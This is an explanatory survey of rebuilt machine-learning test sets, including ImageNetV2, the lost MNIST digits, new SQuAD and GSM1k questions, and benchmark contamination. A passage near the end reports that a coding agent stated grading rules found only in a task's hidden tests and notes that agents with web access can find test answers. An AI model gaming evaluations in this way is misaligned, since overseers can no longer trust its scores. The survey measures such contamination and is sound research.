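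### Correcting the 11.7-point gap

Engstrom and colleagues asked how models would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gets 80% of often-selected images right and 50% of seldom-selected ones. If 60% of the new images are often selected, its accuracy is 68%. If 80% of the old images are, reweighting the new images to match raises its accuracy to 74%. The 6-point difference is due to selection frequency.

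They call their simplest version of this the naive estimate. With 40 votes an image can have 41 possible scores, from 0/40 to 40/40. They took the model's accuracy on new images at each score and weighted it by how common that score was among the old images:

$$\hat{A} = \sum_{k=0}^{40} \text{acc}_{\text{new}}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{40}\right) \cdot p_{\text{old}}\!\left(\tfrac{k}{40}\right)$$

This reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. It still treats each image's share of 40 votes as its true selection frequency, so some of the original bias remains.

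The next method, the jackknife, is a standard way to estimate such a leftover bias. It leaves out one annotator at a time, measures how much the answer changes between 39 votes and 40, and extrapolates to an unlimited number. In the Beta example, the mean is 0.5907 with 39 votes and 0.5909 with 40. Multiplying the difference by 39 and adding it to the 40-vote mean gives 0.599, close to the intended 0.6. On the real data, the jackknife reduced the gap to 4.6 points. The method relies on the bias shrinking roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Here the bias departed slightly from that pattern, in a direction that suggests the jackknife corrects too little.

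For the last estimate, Engstrom and colleagues modelled the true selection frequencies directly as a mixture of three Beta curves, choosing the mixture that made the observed votes most probable. They then fitted a smooth curve for accuracy at each true frequency and combined it with the mixture. The remaining accuracy gap was 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

| Estimate | Remaining gap | What it assumes |
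|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points | The 2019 matching worked |
| Naive | 5.7 points | 40 votes show the true selection frequency |
| Jackknife | 4.6 points | The bias is roughly proportional to 1/n |
| Parametric model | 3.6 points | The fitted curves have the right shape, and votes on an image are independent with equal odds |

The naive estimate needs the least modelling, and it accounts for about half of the drop. The 3.6 figure is less certain than its margin of error suggests, because that margin does not cover the chance that the statistical model is wrong. For example, the model does not allow for differences in how readily workers tick pictures. Engstrom and colleagues expect that allowing for these differences would explain more of the gap.

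They also point out that the original images passed two panels of workers, one that accepted them for ImageNet in about 2010 and one that rated them again in 2018. The new images had to satisfy only the 2018 panel. If the two panels judged by slightly different standards, the original images would be better examples under both standards, and matching old and new images on the 2018 votes would not correct for that.

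The correction also weakens the case against overfitting, which rested mainly on a slope above 1. For their own set of models, Engstrom and colleagues found a slope of 1.13 before the correction and 1.01 after it, with a margin of error of 0.09. Models still kept nearly all of their gains on the new images, so large-scale overfitting remains unlikely. But the margin of error now includes a slope of 0.92, at which models would lose about a twelfth of each gain on the new images. The remaining 3.6-point drop in accuracy could include some overfitting, along with the effects of other differences between the two sets.

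### Pictures with several correct labels

Each ImageNet picture has one official label, which may not name its main subject. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a picture with a groom and a gown in the foreground and a picket fence in the background. The official label is "picket fence", so a model that answers "groom" gets no credit. If the new test has more pictures like this than the original, accuracy will fall even if models recognise objects just as well as before.

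Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, consider this a primary cause of the drop. They took the 100 most accurate models in a large public collection, sampled 215 from the rest, and scored all 315 in three ways.

| Scoring rule | What counts as correct | Gap between old and new test |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | The first guess is the official label | about 6 to 14 points |
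| ReaL | The first guess is any valid label | 0 to 11 points, under 1 for 78 models |
| ASMA | The model gets as many guesses as there are valid labels | 0 to 6 points, under 1 for 4 models |

ReaL, short for "reassessed labels", comes from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). Five people judged each label that a group of models had proposed for an image from the original validation set. A statistical method then estimated each person's reliability and selected the labels to keep. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth opinion because it often rested on expert knowledge. The process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and excluded the 3,163 images left with no label.

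ASMA is Anzaku and colleagues' own measure, which they call average subgroup multi-label accuracy. If an image has three valid labels, they compare them with the model's top three guesses. They average the results separately for images with one label, two labels and so on, and then average those groups with equal weight. (The formula they print also gives credit for every class the model correctly left out. With 1,000 classes, a model with only wrong guesses would still score above 98% on their synthetic test images, which have at most nine labels. The best model's reported score on these images is 74.5%, so the calculation must have been stricter.)

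Giving models more guesses doesn't conclusively show why accuracy fell, because the results depend on how people compiled the lists of valid labels, and they used different procedures for the two tests. The ImageNetV2 lists come from *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024). For these lists, a single strong model proposed 20 labels per image, while the ReaL annotators saw about eight. Two people checked each image. If they disagreed or left out the official label, a more experienced annotator revised the combined list of labels they had ticked. This happened for 6,425 of the 10,000 images.

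A procedure like this tends to find more labels in the same picture. ImageNetV2 has at least 1.9 labels per image, compared with 1.2 in the old set, so a model's first guess has more chances to count as correct on the new test. The label lists also favour the models somewhat, because they include only labels that a model suggested.

### How much could the extra labels explain?

The effect on top-1 accuracy depends on how many more multi-label images the new test has and how much accuracy models lose on each. Let $q_{\text{old}}$ and $q_{\text{new}}$ be the shares of such images, and let $d$ be the difference in top-1 accuracy between single-label and multi-label images. The drop due to the different shares is

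$$(q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}) \times d.$$

If an image has two valid labels and the model picks one of them at random, it will miss the official one half the time, which makes $d$ about 0.5. Shankar and colleagues found more than one valid label on 18.2% of the old images, and accepting any of those labels raised the typical model's accuracy by 8.9 points. If the whole gain came from those images, $d$ was 8.9/18.2, or 0.49, which is close to the value expected from random picking.

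Anzaku and colleagues found more than one label on 15.9% of the old images and 48.5% of the new ones. That difference of 32.6 points would lower top-1 accuracy by about 16 points, more than the entire drop, which suggests that something is wrong with the comparison. Shankar and colleagues used one procedure for both tests. In samples of 1,000 images from each, they found that 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones had more than one label. This difference of 4.4 points explains only about 2 points of the drop, and it could explain at most 4.4 even if models got every multi-label image wrong and every other image right. It is also barely outside the range of chance for samples of this size.

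Estimates of how many of the old images have several labels vary just as widely. The ReaL labels give 16%, Shankar and colleagues' sample gives 30%, and *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) cites a study that found several labels on 40 to 60% of the images in one subset. The estimate depends heavily on how many labels people propose and how readily they accept them, so comparing two datasets means little unless the same procedure was used for both.

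Anzaku and colleagues' results show that the labels can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. When they compared old and new images with the same number of labels, the ReaL scores were broadly similar, but scores on the stricter measure were still lower on the new images in most cases. They acknowledge the remaining difference, yet conclude that models on average do equally well or better on ImageNetV2, which goes beyond what they found.

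The four models with an ASMA gap of less than one point all belong to VOLO, a family of networks whose training included a label for each small patch of an image. Anzaku and colleagues suggest that these labels teach a network to notice more of what is in a picture, but they did not test this by training otherwise identical networks with and without them.

### People on the same images

If the new images were harder to identify, people should do worse on them too. Recht and colleagues first tested this on CIFAR-10. They took the roughly 5% of images in each test set that the most models had misclassified, 500 old and 115 new. Nine Berkeley graduate students saw these images in random order and sorted them into the ten classes without knowing which set each came from.

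The students' accuracy ranged from 67% to 85% on the old images and from 71% to 84% on the new ones. Four did better on the old images and five on the new, and on average they scored 0.8 points higher on the new. But 115 images are very few. For a person with about 78% accuracy, the margin of error on the new images alone is nearly 8 points either way, and adding more students doesn't help much when they all see the same pictures. The experiment also left out the other 95% of each test, and Recht and colleagues called it preliminary.

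Shankar and colleagues made a much larger effort with ImageNet. Three labellers reviewed 182,597 different predictions that 72 models had made on 40,683 images and marked each one as correct or incorrect. They then stayed away from the images for six months to reduce the risk of remembering them. Two new labellers then joined, and all five trained on 3,000 other images from the original validation set. They wrote a 400-page guide to similar classes and got help from a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience, since 118 of the classes are dog breeds.

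For the final test, each person labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in mixed order, choosing from all 1,000 classes. They could consult the guide and 100 training pictures per class, and they spent a median of 26 seconds per image. A person's or model's answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image.

| | Old images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
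| EfficientNet-B8 with AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 0.8 |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | −0.5 |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.7 |

All 72 models lost between 5 and 8 points of accuracy, while no person lost as much as one. FixRes and Human D were almost equal on the old images, but on the new ones FixRes made more than twice as many mistakes as before, and Human D made about a fifth more. The people had trained only on old images, so they had no special preparation for the new ones.

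With 1,000 images per set, the margin of error on each person's drop is between 1.5 and 2.4 points, so a small drop in human accuracy could have gone unnoticed, but one as large as the models' is very unlikely. All five labellers co-wrote the study and helped decide which answers were valid. That may have raised their scores, but it's hard to see why it would have raised them more on the new images. Labellers D and E had not seen any of the test images before, and their results follow the same pattern.

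Shankar and colleagues do not say which of the three versions of ImageNetV2 they drew the 1,000 images from. An even mix would have lowered top-1 accuracy by only about 4 points, judging by the 2019 results. The models lost more than that even under more lenient scoring, so most of the images probably came from the hardest version, MatchedFrequency, which is also the one Engstrom and colleagues studied.

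People and models also got different images wrong. All five people got the same ten images wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models got the same 27 images wrong, 19 of them of objects, such as a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both groups. On the 590 classes of objects, the best people scored about 99% on both the original and the rebuilt test, while FixRes fell from 95% to 89%.

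### Why the shares do not add up

The 11.7-point drop can't be divided among these explanations by simply adding up their estimated effects. Engstrom and colleagues attribute 8.1 points to selection frequency. Accepting all valid labels reduces a drop of about 11 points to between 5 and 8, a reduction of 3 to 6 points. Adding these effects gives 11 to 14 points, which would leave little or nothing for the weakness that the human experiment revealed.

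The sum is wrong because the same image can count under both headings. Take a photo of a cluttered desk that the search engine returned for "mouse". Some workers will overlook the mouse, which lowers the selection frequency, and a model may well answer "desk", which top-1 scoring counts as an error. An invented example shows what this does to the totals. Suppose a model makes 12 more mistakes per 100 images on the new test:

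| Kind of image | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|
| Seldom selected, several valid labels | 5 |
| Seldom selected, one valid label | 3 |
| Often selected, several valid labels | 1 |
| Often selected, one valid label | 3 |

In this example, correcting for selection frequency alone removes 8 of these 12 mistakes, and correcting for labels alone removes 6. Correcting for both removes 9 and leaves 3, because either correction alone removes the same 5. Neither Engstrom nor Anzaku nor Shankar and their colleagues made both corrections on the same images, so the real overlap is unknown.

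Selection frequency helps explain how the new test came to contain more difficult images, but not why models do badly on those images when trained people don't. The human results concern the second question, so they do not account for another share of the gap. Engstrom and colleagues' correction and Shankar and colleagues' experiment can therefore both be right, although only the experiment seems to count against the models.

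There is still some tension between the two findings, because the five labellers did equally well on both tests while crowd workers selected the new images less often. But the crowd workers were doing a different job. They had little training and quickly decided whether a picture showed one given class, whereas the labellers had studied the classes for weeks and could look things up. Training and time seem able to overcome whatever makes the new images less convincing to crowd workers. Shankar and colleagues leave open whether people without such training would also do equally well on both tests.

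Each explanation implies something different about how good the models are. If the 2019 matching picked harder images by accident, the old scores are about right for images of the old kind, and a faithful replication would lower accuracy by less than 11.7 points. If missing labels caused the drop, some correct answers were counted as mistakes, and the models are better than either score indicates. The human experiment points to a real weakness, since a somewhat different mix of ordinary photos is enough to lower the models' accuracy by several points. The evidence supports all three explanations to some degree. It is strongest for the matching bias, which shows up even in the original votes, and for a remaining weakness in the models of 2020. It is weakest for the claim that missing labels account for most of the drop.

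The creators of ImageNetV2 do not seem to have published a direct reply to Engstrom and colleagues. All four worked on the human experiment, which appeared at the same conference in 2020 and does not discuss the matching bias. Three also contributed to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), which covers 204 models under 213 test conditions. In that study, models that coped with artificial changes, such as added noise, often coped little or no better with natural differences between datasets.

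Typical networks also lost about 8 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, although two of the explanations for the ImageNet drop fit that test less well. Its makers matched images by known keywords, not by crowd votes, so the bias that Engstrom and colleagues describe could not have arisen in the same way. Its ten classes are also broad and rarely overlap, so few images could correctly take a second label.

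## Rebuilt tests for digits, reading comprehension and language models

Researchers have also followed the original procedures to rebuild tests for handwriting, reading comprehension and arithmetic, with much more varied results. Error rates on a rebuilt digit test rose by less than half a point. Reading systems lost 1.5 or 17 points, depending on where the new texts came from, and the best language models of 2024 did about as well on new arithmetic problems as on old ones. These teams could also hold different factors constant, which helps to show what causes any drop.

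### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST is a 1994 collection of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, drawn from a larger archive at NIST. NIST had collected its training digits from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test digits from 500 high-school students, whose writing was considerably harder to read. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups so that their training and test sets would be alike. They prepared 60,000 test images but released only 10,000, possibly because the computers of the time were too slow for more. The other 50,000 were lost.

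Those missing digits are close to the "super hold-out" that Recht and colleagues wished for, because the dataset's original makers had prepared them and nobody could have tuned a model on them. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) set out to recover them from the NIST archive.

The two-paragraph written recipe for MNIST specified fairly precisely which digits to take, but gave little detail on how to crop, shrink and centre them. Even the instructions for choosing digits were incomplete, since following them produced one zero too many and one eight too few. The extra zero was a duplicate that MNIST's makers had removed without mentioning it.

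To reproduce MNIST's image processing, Yadav and Bottou started with an unusual resizing routine they knew from old code. They then compared digits they could identify in both versions. For example, the lightest zero in their training set matched the lightest zero in MNIST, so any difference in the grey pixels along its edges pointed to a mistake in their processing. After several rounds of corrections, the largest difference at any pixel was usually one grey level out of 255. They tuned the processing only on training images, so the test images remained an independent check.

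Most of this precision made no difference to the models. Even the first version, whose digits could not be reliably matched to the originals, gave experimental results very much like MNIST's. But an undocumented rounding error in the original code did matter. It leaves the digits half a pixel off centre, and models trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test.

| Model, trained on MNIST | Error on the official 10,000 | Error on the lost 50,000 | Rise in points |
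|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 |
| Best model from a public MNIST challenge | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 |

Yadav and Bottou also rebuilt the official 10,000 test digits. These models' error rates on the rebuilt digits were within 0.01 points of their error rates on the originals, so flaws in the reconstruction can't explain the rise.

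Each rise in error rate is small in absolute terms, but VGG-11's error rate was 43% higher on the lost images than on the official ones. For some models, the rise could be due to chance. The error rate rose for every model, but all of them were tested on the same 10,000 official digits, so if those happened to be slightly easy, every model would have done better on them.

Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use of a test set distorts scores, but far less than people had feared. The order of the models hardly changed, which they attribute to comparing models on the same digits. Part of the rise in error rates may have another cause, because the official test set is not quite a random sample of the 60,000 digits. The half written by students seems to be random, but the other half comes from just 48 Census employees whose digits were adjacent in the archive, and almost all the employees'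 digits among the lost images are by other people. Employees wrote clearly and caused few errors, so this probably matters little. Even if reuse caused the whole rise, 25 years of it raised these models' error rates by no more than about 0.4 percentage points.

### Four new tests for reading comprehension

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, has been in use since 2016. Each example is a passage from Wikipedia with a question about it, and the answer is a stretch of words from the passage. The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlap. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that are in the reference answer, and $R$ the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave, then

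$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the reference answer is "football team" and a model answers "entire football team", $P$ is 2/3, $R$ is 1 and the score is 0.8. When there are several reference answers, only the best match counts.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, could follow the original data collection procedure much more closely than the ImageNet team. SQuAD's creators gave them the original code where it still existed. They drew 48 new articles at random from the original list of 10,000 and used the text as it stood around June 2016, when SQuAD came out. Crowd workers had the same screens, instructions, qualification requirements, time and inflation-adjusted pay. The two differences were that the original platform for reaching workers no longer existed, and that each task covered at most five paragraphs instead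 of a whole article, because workers preferred shorter tasks.

The researchers then ran more than 100 models exactly as developers had submitted them to the SQuAD leaderboard. The models' F1 scores on the new Wikipedia questions differed from their old scores by 1.5 points on average, and by at most 2.7 points for 95% of the models. This is the clearest case so far of a crowd-labelled test that people could reproduce by following the original procedure.

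Miller and colleagues find no evidence that reuse had inflated the old scores. Better models did tend to lose more on the new test, which looks like overfitting. The line relating new scores to old ones has a slope of 0.92, and XLNet, the best model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while a much weaker one fell only from 77.2 to 76.5. But people's scores dropped about as much as XLNet's. Some of the researchers practised on 500 training examples and then answered about 1,000 questions from each test, and their average fell from 95.1 to 92.4. Reuse is unlikely to explain their drop, because nobody had selected them for their SQuAD scores. A more likely reason is that the new reference answers are slightly less consistent, which would lower the best readers' scores most because they make the fewest other errors.

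The team also applied the same procedure to New York Times articles from 2015, Reddit posts from January 2016 and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passage lengths to those in SQuAD.

| New test | Questions | Average drop, models | Drop, BERT-Large | Drop, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
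| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

All these drops are measured from the original SQuAD, but the new Wikipedia test is a better baseline because it shares its workers and procedure with the other three new tests. Compared with that test, people scored only 0.2 points lower on Reddit and 0.3 lower on Amazon, while the average model scored about 12.5 and 16 points lower. Since the labelling procedure was the same, the models' losses must come from the texts and the questions people wrote about them. This distribution gap has a known cause, unlike the one on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

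To find out what in the text caused the drop, Miller and colleagues compared the tests by type of answer, by how differently question and passage were worded, and by the reasoning needed. For instance, 20% of a hand-checked sample from Reddit required world knowledge to connect the question's wording to the passage's, compared with 8% in SQuAD. Reweighting the old scores to match such differences explained little or none of the drop. They also tested models that other teams had trained on several reading datasets. The best of these did better on Reddit and Amazon than any model trained for SQuAD alone, but many others improved little or not at all.

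The average drop can also be small even when one model's drop is large. XLNet stayed in first place on the new Wikipedia test but lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times questions, far more than a close variant of the same model. The researchers suspected that unusual punctuation characters caused the drop, but it remained after they replaced those characters.

### New arithmetic problems for language models

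GSM8k is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, and anyone can post a test and its answers online, so a high score might reflect memorised answers. Zhang, Da and colleagues checked this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), using 1,205 new problems called GSM1k.

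Annotators in the United States saw three GSM8k problems and wrote a new one of similar difficulty. They could not paraphrase the examples, reuse a setting from their own earlier problems or get help from a chatbot. The answer had to be a positive whole number that could be found using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

To match difficulty, Zhang's team estimated how many steps each GSM8k problem takes by counting the calculations marked in its solution. They then asked annotators to write problems with the same mix of step counts, and showed them examples of matching length. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team then removed 170 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in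 GSM8k, because language models do worse with big numbers.

They tested the match in three ways:

- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem among five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, which is within chance of the 20% expected from guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- Two language models from before GSM8k's publication, or trained on data from before it, scored about the same on both sets.

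The last two checks are weaker than they look. The number of problems solved varied by about one from person to person, and too few people took part to reveal a difference in difficulty of a few per cent. GPT-2, one of the old models, solved less than 1% of either set, which is too little to show which set is harder. Zhang and colleagues call the two tests highly similar but not identically distributed.

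They tested more than 60 models, mostly with a standard prompt that begins with five solved GSM8k training problems. They also tried an alternative prompt with worked examples from other sources and a different answer format. In the table, a positive drop means a lower score on the new problems.

| Model | GSM8k, standard prompt | GSM1k, standard prompt | Drop, standard prompt | Drop, alternative prompt |
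|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (built on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
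| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did about equally well on both sets. This is unlike the rebuilt ImageNet test, where every model lost accuracy. If the new problems were just harder, GPT-4o and Claude should have lost accuracy too.

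The drops for single models are less certain. For a model that solves about half the problems, chance alone can produce a difference of almost four points, and the choice of prompt also affects the result. Nine models lost more than five points with the standard prompt and five with the alternative, but only three with both. DeepSeek's mathematics model went from 18.7% to 76.0% on GSM8k when the prompt changed, probably because the scoring program counts a right answer in the wrong format as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues report that the pattern across families is broadly similar with either prompt. That pattern is more reliable than any one model's drop, though even the Phi family's losses shrank considerably when the prompt changed.

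To see whether memory was responsible, the team measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8k test problems. A model that has seen a text in training tends to give it a higher probability. They averaged the logarithm of this probability over the number of characters $c$,

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the next piece of text and $x_{<i}$ everything before it. Models that found the test more probable did tend to lose more on the new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.36 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

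The relationship is loose. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test text the lowest probability and its instruction-trained version assigned it the highest, yet their accuracy fell by nearly the same amount. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability but lost little accuracy. Their training data are public and contain a very small number of GSM8k problems. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. It was trained partly on artificially generated solutions that a second model had graded step by step, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this grading passed on GSM8k's lines of reasoning without the problems themselves. Developers can also fit a model to a test by collecting training data that resemble it, or by keeping whichever version of the model scores best on it.

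A model whose score drops may still do more than recite answers. Phi-2 lost six points and still solved half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. The leading models lost nothing, perhaps because their developers filtered the data more carefully, or because the models are good enough at arithmetic that having seen the test hardly matters. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

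### When the test questions are in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) illustrates it with two students who both score 92% in an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by having seen the answer key. Like repeated tuning on a test, contamination adds to the adaptivity gap, but it can happen in a single training run.

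This makes a drop on a rebuilt test ambiguous. The new questions may be harder, or the model may have been trained on the old ones. One way to tell is to apply the same rebuilding procedure to a second test that few models could have been trained on. *VeRA* (2026) reports such a comparison for 16 models, using problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each new problem needs the same computation as an old one but starts from different inputs. Average accuracy fell by 14.2 points on the 2024 AIME problems, but by only about one point on Beyond-AIME, a less widely circulated set. The 13.2-point difference is hard to explain by the rewriting alone, and all 16 models showed a larger drop on the AIME problems. The error range for the difference, 9.9 to 16.4 points, accounts for variation between models but not for chance in which problems were in the set.

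Researchers can also check how well new questions match the old ones before testing any models on them. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) does this for TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. It accepts a new set as a substitute for the old one only if four separate tests fail to show that the two come from different distributions. The odd-one-out game for GSM1k had the same purpose. Passing such checks does not prove that the sets match, because a small sample may miss a difference.

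In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported more direct evidence. Its researchers studied four base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models went on to write the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. One reproduced a programming problem, including its original misspelling, "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, with any answer options and the reference answer, and the prompt did not contain it.

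| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8k (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score on 20 tests | 78.0 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Average with leaked questions marked wrong | 76.5 | 78.6 | 75.0 | 68.6 |

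The first four rows show the percentage of each test that leaked. ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, has the highest average score of the four models, but the lowest when its leaked questions are counted as wrong. A zero means that the model reproduced none of the test under these conditions, though the test may still have been in its training data.

The adjusted score is harsh because it assumes that the model could not have answered any leaked question by itself. On GSM8k it cuts ERNIE's accuracy from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only about 19.9% of the problems were counted as not leaked, so ERNIE answered roughly 86% of those correctly, compared with 92% of the leaked ones. If the problems counted as not leaked were truly absent from its training data, memorisation added about five points to its score, rather than the 74 implied by the adjustment. They may well have been in the data without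 ERNIE reproducing them, in which case 86% is also too high. The figures prove beyond reasonable doubt that ERNIE was exposed to test problems, but they don't show how much this inflated its score. Only new problems, as in GSM1k, could measure that.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also covers finished models working as programming agents. Its researchers reran 89 coding tasks alongside versions from the MaxxBench test with slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. There was no unfamiliar control set like Beyond-AIME, so part of these drops could be because the altered tasks are harder.

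In another of its experiments, which does not depend on difficulty, the researchers looked for cases in which a model stated grading rules that appear only in a task's hidden tests. One task requires a four-part harmony in the style of Bach but does not specify how high or low each voice may go. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. During ordinary work, it stated such rules in 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in one. An automatic judge made these counts, so they may contain some errors.

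Contamination as large as ERNIE's can clearly change which model ranks first, but it seems to be unusual. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 released models on original and paraphrased questions and found that most of the score inflation was common to all of them.

Test makers have mostly responded by replacing old tests or keeping new ones private. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix real faults in published software. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the test stopped being useful for comparing the best models once they had nearly reached its ceiling and nobody could rule out contamination. Its successor also needed a revised edition to repair faulty tasks and make cheating harder. *Benchmark Contamination* points out that keeping a test set secret removes only one source of inflated scores. Contamination can also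 happen during the test itself, for example when an agent with web access finds the answers.

### Random subsets and red circles

Models can also rank differently on a rebuilt test because the test is small, even when the questions are new to the models and were collected by the same procedure. Feng, Lian and colleagues showed this in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (December 2025) for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They studied tasks with markers drawn on the picture. In one, two points are labelled A and B, and the model has to say which is closer to the camera. The best-known test of this kind, BLINK, has only about 100 examples per task.

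The team built a much larger collection called VPBench, drew 1,000 random subsets of 100 questions from it and ranked nine models on each. The rankings differed widely, entirely because of sampling error, since all the subsets came from the same pool and were equally valid as tests. A model with a true accuracy of 75% can score anywhere from about 66% to 84% on 100 questions, and these models were often closer together than that. The models' BLINK scores for judging depth are all multiples of 1/85, which implies that the test had 85 questions. The models in second to sixth place scored between 77.6% and 75.3%, a difference of two correct answers.

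Rankings on the full VPBench were much steadier. Rankings on MME, a general test of knowledge about images, varied less even with 100 questions, because models answer most of its questions correctly.

BLINK's usual marker is a small red circle with the label above it. Feng and colleagues tried 16 other styles, varying the marker's colour, shape and size and the label's text and position, while keeping the images and questions the same. They resampled the questions many times and compared each model's accuracy with the usual marker and an alternative on the same sample, so that an easy or hard sample would affect both equally. For every model, at least one style made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

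That finding alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because with 16 comparisons per model at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce nearly one "significant" style for each model. The size of the effects is more convincing. Smaller label text lowered the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout and InternVL3-8B by more than 10 points at matching the same object part in two images, and moved Llama from third place to sixth. These drops occurred on VPBench, which is about ten times as large as BLINK, so chance is not a plausible cause. Like any distribution gap, the effect would remain in a bigger test.

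On BLINK itself, InternVL3-8B fell from 76.5% to 63.5%, and from fourth place to eighth, when the marker changed from a circle to a square. That fall is too large to ignore. With larger label text the model rose to third, ahead of the much bigger Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this means almost nothing because it got only one more answer right.

### Tests written by a different AI model

AI systems now write many tests, so the choice of system has become part of the data-collection procedure. *DRBench Pro* tests "deep research" agents, which search for information and write long reports. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, chose related topics by following links between Wikipedia articles, then wrote 144 research questions and a checklist of 44,102 facts and connections that a good report might cover. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first among 16 agents with 57.0% coverage, and Grok 4.5 was second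 with 51.0%. Models may do better on tests written by closely related models.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from another company, rebuild the test from the same starting articles, and compared four agents on ten cases.

| Agent | Coverage, test by Claude | Coverage, test by Kimi | Drop in points | Average rank, Claude's test and Kimi's |
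|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8% | 40.2% | 16.6 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.3% | 37.6% | 13.6 | 2.5, 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.7% | 34.2% | 12.4 | 3.0, 2.7 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.1% | 25.8% | 18.3 | 3.3, 3.6 |

All four agents lost between 12 and 18 points. A drop that large from the same starting articles is probably a real effect of the change of author. Kimi rebuilt the map of topics, the questions and the checklist together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the test harder.

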